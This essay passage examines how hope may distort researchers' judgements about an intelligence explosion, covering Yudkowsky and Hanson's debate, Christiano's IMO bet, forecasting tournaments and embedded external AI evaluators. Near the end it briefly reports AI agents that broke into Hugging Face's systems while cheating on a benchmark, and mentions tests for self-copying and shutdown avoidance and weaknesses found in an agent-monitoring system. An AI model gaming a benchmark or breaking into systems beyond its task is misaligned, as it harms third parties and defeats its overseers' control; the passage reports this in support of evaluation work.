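People write about these researchers because their theories failed. Suppose 100 hopeful researchers and 100 indifferent ones each have an ambitious theory, and 5% of each group turn out to be right. Hope makes no difference here, yet a historian can still find 95 hopeful researchers who failed. To show that hope causes errors, the historian would have to compare the two groups' failure rates, but few people record the cases of researchers who lost interest in a theory that was wrong.

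Garfinkel said from the start that the examples in his criticism of Yudkowsky were cherry-picked. After a long discussion, he added that he should have explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind. He thought these were quite plausibly a biased sample, and suspected that more reflection would have turned up examples in Yudkowsky's favour. One commenter objected that most people without a mixed record have made no big claims, so a mixed record is "the price of entry". Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said that whether to trust his probabilities was a separate question.

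Another weakness of autobiography is that the author already knows how things turned out. Yudkowsky warned that people reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, and he did not trust his own account of the 1997 argument. He also found his old writings too painful to reread. The 1998 message agrees with his later account on the main points, including his certainty that superintelligent beings would be ethical. But it also shows that he was already worrying about the influence of his own desires, which a reader of the 2008 posts might not guess.

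These cases leave out the researchers who hoped just as much and were right. Geoffrey Hinton became convinced in the 1970s that the way to build intelligence was to have networks of simple connected units learn from examples, as he thought the brain did. His doctoral supervisor urged him to work on something else, and for much of the next thirty years most AI researchers preferred other methods. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the correct label was missing from their network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years, and today's language models descend from that work.

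Hinton had long been publicly committed to a favoured theory and obviously wanted it to succeed. Before 2012, a critic could have made much the same case against him as against Lenat. Yudkowsky once said something similar about the early enthusiasts for neural networks. He described their hope that the networks would turn out to be intelligent as wishful thinking, closer to alchemy than to engineering.

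## Safeguards and how well they work

In 1990 neither Hinton nor his critics had a sure way to tell whether he believed in neural networks because of the evidence or because he wanted them to work. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have proposed ways to keep wishes from distorting judgement. A researcher can try some of them alone, while others need an opponent, a market or an inspector. Hardly anyone has tested the solitary methods on beliefs about AI. Scoring and inspection have more evidence behind them, but they work best on questions that somebody can settle within a year or two.

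### Picturing the unwanted answer

People who find an idea unbearable tend to reject it before weighing it. In *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that before judging whether such an idea is true, you picture what the world would be like if it were, and what you would do there. Once you know you could live with the answer, you have less reason to argue against it.

Yudkowsky tried this on Hanson during their debate, in *Singletons Rule OK*, a post of 30 November 2008. A *singleton* is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top, such as a world government or a superintelligence that nobody can resist. Hanson had just written about "total tech wars", warning that people who expect one side to win everything may refuse to cooperate with anyone else. Yudkowsky thought that a local explosion would give some project the option of becoming a singleton,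 whether or not anybody liked this. He noticed how strongly Hanson disliked the idea, and asked whether Hanson could picture what he would do if it were true, whatever probability he gave it.

Yudkowsky then gave his own line of retreat. He abhorred the opposite future, in which countless independent powers would waste the universe's resources on attack and defence. If no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would work towards a society of *uploads*, people running as software. They would live under something like a constitution, built into their operating system and controlled by majority vote.

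Hanson first answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky said this did not count as a retreat. He compared Hanson's answer to that of a religious believer who tries to imagine a world without God and pictures only a lifetime of ignoring the void in his heart. Even a single line would be enough, Yudkowsky said, such as campaigning for regulations that slow down AI while people find ways to enhance human intelligence. Hanson replied that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his coalition. In another post that day, which the two included in the book of their debate, Hanson had already accepted that trying to build the first friendly AI would be reasonable if the rest of Yudkowsky's picture were correct.

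Hanson had a line of retreat, and he still found a local intelligence explosion very hard to believe. Perhaps dread had never influenced his estimate, or perhaps preparing a line of retreat does not work. The best evidence that it works comes from Yudkowsky's history, and it is mixed. His backup plan for giving an AI a morality made it easier for him to admit that he might be wrong, but also easier to put off giving up his old theory.

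*Leave a Line of Retreat* recommends visualising an unwelcome reality as preparation for judging the arguments. A reader of the LessWrong rerun objected that visualising it is not an argument, which is true but does not count against using it as preparation. The comments on *Singletons Rule OK* show a more serious problem. One commenter accepted the advice but could not stop dreading a singleton, because he expected absolute power to end in tyranny. Another had worried for months about one of Yudkowsky's examples, a sadist who tortures captive minds in a private solar system, before it occurred to him that a hundred armed neighbours could make the sadist stop. Yudkowsky doubted that the neighbours would know about the torture. Still, the commenter had learned how little he could trust his own thinking on such subjects, and someone in that position may picture the unwanted future badly.

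Yudkowsky also prepared for only part of what he stood to lose. He pictured a good future without an intelligence explosion, but not one in which his theory of intelligence was wrong and his institute had made little difference. A researcher who hopes to win by having the best theory would need to picture a future in which somebody else's method works, AI improves at an ordinary pace, and the researcher has a decent job that many other people could do.

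### Asking about the opposite result

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a more specific exercise in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it does not. People usually think the study that agrees with them is better, and come away more convinced than before. Asking some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge, made no real difference. The psychologists asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. These participants judged the two studies more evenly, and their opinions did not become more extreme.

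This exercise targets the double standard that Yudkowsky found in himself. For example, an AI developer might dismiss METR's first trial, which found that AI slowed programmers down, because it had only 16 participants. The developer should ask whether they would also have dismissed the trial if the programmers had worked 19% faster with AI. A sceptic who often cites the slowdown should ask whether they would have accepted a speedup from the same trial.

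The exercise can't help with evidence that a person never looks for. It can also backfire if people have to come up with too many alternatives. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways in which a past event could have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives. A specialist who has defended a theory for twenty years has a different problem, because they can easily list ten objections but already have a reply to each.

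### Choosing past cases

A *reference class* is a set of similar past cases that people use to estimate how a new one will turn out. A researcher using one to judge whether a new method will lead to superintelligence, as they expect, would ask how often promising methods have done what their inventors hoped before thinking about what makes this one special. This counters the habit of judging a plan by how convincing its story is.

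The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. In 2008 Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's scenario had an AI doubling its abilities in perhaps an hour, far out of proportion to any earlier growth. His own reference class was past accelerations in economic growth. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after the invention of farming, and every 15 years after the rise of industry. Farming therefore sped up growth about 280-fold and industry 60-fold. If the next speedup fell between those two, the economy would double every three weeks to three months or so. That is extremely fast, but it describes the whole world economy, and the calculation doesn't show that one project would outgrow everyone else.

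Other classes give other answers.

| Past cases | What they suggest about an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| The rise of farming and industry | Growth may speed up enormously, but much of the world will share in it |
| The arrival of a more intelligent species | The newcomer takes over, and many others die out |
| New designs in AI, such as the transformer | Competitors copy the design within a few years |
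| Long arguments about the distant future | The forecast is probably wrong |

The second class played a large part in a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together people who disagreed about whether AI might destroy humanity. The worried participants started from the fact that humans had driven large mammals to extinction on most continents, and the sceptics from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Both sides agreed that base rates are harder to use when an event has no precedent and no obvious reference class.

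A commenter on the project added the class of long, complex arguments about the future. He thought such arguments are usually wrong and that people should not expect theirs to be an exception. Another commenter thought this was unfair to the worried side, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

The choice of reference class is so open that a wish can influence it. Forecasters can reduce this risk by choosing several classes before working out what each implies, then publishing all the results. But even people with no apparent stake can choose badly, as the economists who predicted a speed-up in METR's first trial probably did.

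### The Olympiad forecasts

Two people who disagree can each state a probability, agree on how to settle the matter, and bet money or only their reputations. This exposes forecasts that are too vague to be proved wrong, and it discourages boasting. It may do less to reduce sincere wishful thinking. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger bonuses for accuracy usually did not reduce wishful thinking.

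In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, worked with him to find a disagreement of this kind. They settled on a bet, with no money staked, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

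Christiano explained in advance what a gold medal would teach him. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Such plans have to balance. If he thought gold had an 8% chance and would then believe in a hard takeoff at 50%, his belief after a failure should be *x*, where

0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × *x* = 30%.

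This makes *x* about 28.3%. Writing the plan down shows when someone would be treating every possible result as support, by becoming more confident after a success and no less confident after a failure.

Christiano also worked out how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold should double the odds that Yudkowsky was the better guide. A failure to win gold would raise the odds in Christiano's favour by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. After a commenter called this adjustment far too strong, Christiano agreed that it was unreasonable as a rule for other people, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question.

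In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A public prediction market on the question rose to 93% and later resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

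The wording of the forecasts mattered. Yudkowsky and Christiano based them on a challenge that originally required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest. OpenAI's unreleased model would not have counted under that condition, which Yudkowsky rejected as a foolish obstacle. The deadlines also caused confusion. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas his own 8% was for an AI built before the contest that summer. A model built in October could therefore have proved Yudkowsky right without proving Christiano wrong.

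The forecast about the hardest problem shows this even better. Christiano's rule usually picked problem 6, but it picked problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Both were true in 2024, so the rule picked problem 3. That year Google DeepMind reported that its systems had solved four of the six problems, though some took up to three days. The systems solved problem 6, which most contestants found hardest and only five solved, but they failed to solve problem 3, as had every other AI.

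Yudkowsky came out ahead of Christiano on the gold medal, but both had thought it unlikely. The result is also weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. Christiano had warned beforehand that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. After the market resolved, one commenter said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a real bet with a named adjudicator, and raises the question of how winning such bets could get people to change their minds.

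Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for a bet closer to their main disagreement. Yudkowsky suggested betting on whether the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ends, which he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win until the end of the world was close. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round a similar problem by paying Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. But doubling in 13 years is only about 5.5% a year, so Yudkowsky might have accepted the money just as a loan.

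Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on an event, also have trouble with long waits. Suppose a contract costs $70 and pays $100 in twenty years if no intelligence explosion has happened. Even a buyer certain of collecting would earn only 1.8% a year, and could earn more from ordinary bonds. The price could therefore stay at $70 even if every trader thought an explosion almost impossible. Commenters on the Olympiad market noticed the same problem on a smaller scale, and the market's creator suggested interest-free loans as one remedy.

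### What a score can prove

When Yudkowsky posted a list of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, Hanson replied that scoring forecasts requires a probability for each one and someone else's forecasts of the same events. Kurzweil's list had neither. When both are available, the usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

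Suppose Anna gives a 70% chance, and Ben a 30% chance, that before a set date an AI company will report that AI has caused a sustained doubling of its research speed. If no company reports this, Anna scores 0.7² = 0.49 and Ben scores 0.3² = 0.09. If a company does, Anna scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.49.

The score discourages exaggeration. If Anna sincerely believes the probability is 70%, she should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Announcing 90% to impress investors would give her a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. But if a wish has already raised her sincere belief from 50% to 70%, the score gives her no warning until the date arrives.

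Even then, one question proves very little. If Anna's 70% is exactly right, the event will still not happen three times in ten, and Ben will look like the better forecaster. If they give the same pair of forecasts on five independent questions, Ben will beat her 16% of the time. It takes 15 questions to bring this down to 5%. But 15 questions about AI are rarely independent, because one unexpected advance can decide most of them at once.

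The wording can also reverse the scores. Suppose that when the date arrives, a company's staff say they work 2.5 times as fast with AI. Its models have been improving 2.2 times as fast as before, but the company has also doubled its computing power, and AI alone would have made them improve 1.4 times as fast.

| What the question asks | Answer | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do staff report working at least twice as fast? | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
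| Are models improving at least twice as fast, from any cause? | Yes | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Has AI alone made them improve at least twice as fast? | No | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Anna and Ben could both describe any of these as "a twofold acceleration". The gains that programmers claimed in METR's survey differ in the same way from the acceleration that Anthropic looked for in its system card. The word "reported" also matters, because Ben would get the better score if a company kept its acceleration secret.

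The best evidence that people can learn to forecast more accurately comes from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. An American intelligence research agency had organised a tournament on world events, and the psychologists randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different conditions. Some received less than an hour of training in using reference classes, averaging several estimates and watching for common biases, which improved their Brier scores by roughly 10%. Working in teams also helped. The psychologists put the most accurate 2% into teams of "superforecasters", who did better still the following year.

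Random assignment shows that training caused the improvement. But the tournament did not measure whether people became less wishful, and most of its questions had answers within months. Superforecasters have done poorly on AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave an average probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred. They had been selected for accuracy on world events and had little obvious reason to want AI progress to be slow, so general forecasting skill does not guarantee good judgement about AI. Forecasters can at least publish claims that others can check, as the AI Futures Project did before grading *AI 2027*.

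### Eight weeks of argument

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to test or describe their disagreement. Each side can point out where the other has chosen convenient evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its project on AI risk as an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to the 2022 tournament. Each side had 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried group were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

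The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

Neither group's views moved much. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused these changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Resolving one of the best cruxes should close only about 5% of the gap.

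Both the worried group and the sceptics thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The typical sceptic therefore seems to have expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after AI overtook them at most mental work, while the worried group expected no such delay. They disagreed about what follows human-level AI, which is the subject of the intelligence explosion argument.

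Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether motives were partly responsible. One commenter argued that the motives were unequal, because the worried specialists may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This resembles the charge of wishful thinking, but the project did not test it, and the sceptics may have had their own motive, not to look gullible. The worried group did move further than the sceptics in percentage points.

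Stubbornness of this kind is common in science. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers described some change of belief after their own collaborations, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, but often came to see more precisely when it applied. In an argument about AI, the two sides might likewise replace "an explosion is likely" with an agreed list of the conditions under which one would happen.

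### Signs that would come early enough

If an intelligence explosion takes weeks, nobody will have time to compare Brier scores and change course. If none has happened by 2035, its advocates can say that it is still coming. Advocates and critics therefore need to agree on signs that would appear earlier, and a few signs already have some support from both.

| Early sign | Who accepts it | What it would show |
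|---|---|---|
| By 2030, METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Both groups in the 2023 project | Finding it would worry sceptics; not finding it would reassure the others |
| Respected people on one's own side change their minds | Both groups in the 2023 project | Someone with similar assumptions found new evidence convincing |
| The world economy doubles within four years, before any sudden takeoff | Christiano and Yudkowsky | Takeoff is gradual |
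| AI doubles in ability faster than competitors can catch up | Hanson and Yudkowsky, in their 2008 debate | A local explosion is more likely |

The sign about doubling times is the most relevant to a local explosion. Hanson said the key issue was that an AI might improve in much less time than the leading team's lead or its competitors' reaction time. Yudkowsky described three possibilities. Progress may be so smooth that no team can win everything, even by keeping secrets. It may be steep enough that a team wins if it keeps its discoveries to itself. Or it may contain cliffs, where one more discovery lets a team take over even after years of sharing its discoveries. He put AI in the third group. Measurements of doubling times and leads can distinguish smooth progress from steep progress, but there might be no sign of a cliff before someone reached it.

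The test for copying and avoiding shutdown is also ambiguous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The break-in was real and harmful, and the agents' developers did not intend it. Whether it counts as the capability in the question again depends on the exact wording, since breaking into another company's computers is different from surviving there.

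In the 2023 project, neither near-term economic effects nor progress in many AI abilities would have changed participants' minds much. Sceptics and advocates who argue about the latest benchmark may be arguing about evidence that neither side considers decisive.

### Declaring interests

Scientific journals ask authors to declare money they have received from companies, so that readers will trust them less where their interests are involved. Disclosure doesn't change how the authors reason, and readers may not correct enough for any bias.

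In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advisers and the people they advise. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly, with suggestions from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the volunteers guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they gave even higher suggestions, perhaps because they felt the volunteers had fair warning. The volunteers made some allowance for the disclosure, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when they knew nothing about the payments.

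Ordinary conflict-of-interest declarations would also miss much of the motive that critics have in mind. They cover shares and consulting fees, but not whether a researcher has spent fifteen years on a method that will matter enormously if an intelligence explosion comes soon. Researchers could declare that too, along with their past predictions. Readers would still have to judge how much it influenced the author's conclusions, and in most cases the author knows little more about that than they do.

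### Outsiders inside the companies

An outside evaluator can go further than a declaration by checking the evidence. This targets beliefs that exceed the evidence, whatever caused them. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative. From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An outsider can notice when a correct conclusion is inadequately supported, which is hard for people who already believe it.

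Until recently, most external evaluators tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models as well as on the models themselves. Its conclusion that embedded evaluators are necessary would create work for organisations like Apollo.

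On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The companies have since kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working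 with SecureBio and talking to several other organisations. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess or depend on them financially. Its arrangement with Accenture seems to be in tension with that standard.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that METR's six-person team cannot audit a company like Anthropic and would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred the arrangement to having no evaluators, and thought the real test was whether the team would grow as the models became more capable.

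OpenAI's pledge ran into trouble sooner. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, evaluators who rely on employees for information would learn less.

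On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

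Outsiders have already found problems that the companies missed. According to METR's *Updates* (22 October), one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But companies still have considerable control over what evaluators can see and publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in companies may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on company decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to test and report on publicly.

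Evaluators may also have wishes that affect their judgment. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to track AI systems that improve themselves. An organisation that studies a danger becomes more important if the danger looks real, and its staff may have joined because they already expected an intelligence explosion. But METR agreed in May that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low, which went against that interest. Evaluators who had different expectations and worked from the same evidence would provide a better check than several who share METR's expectations.
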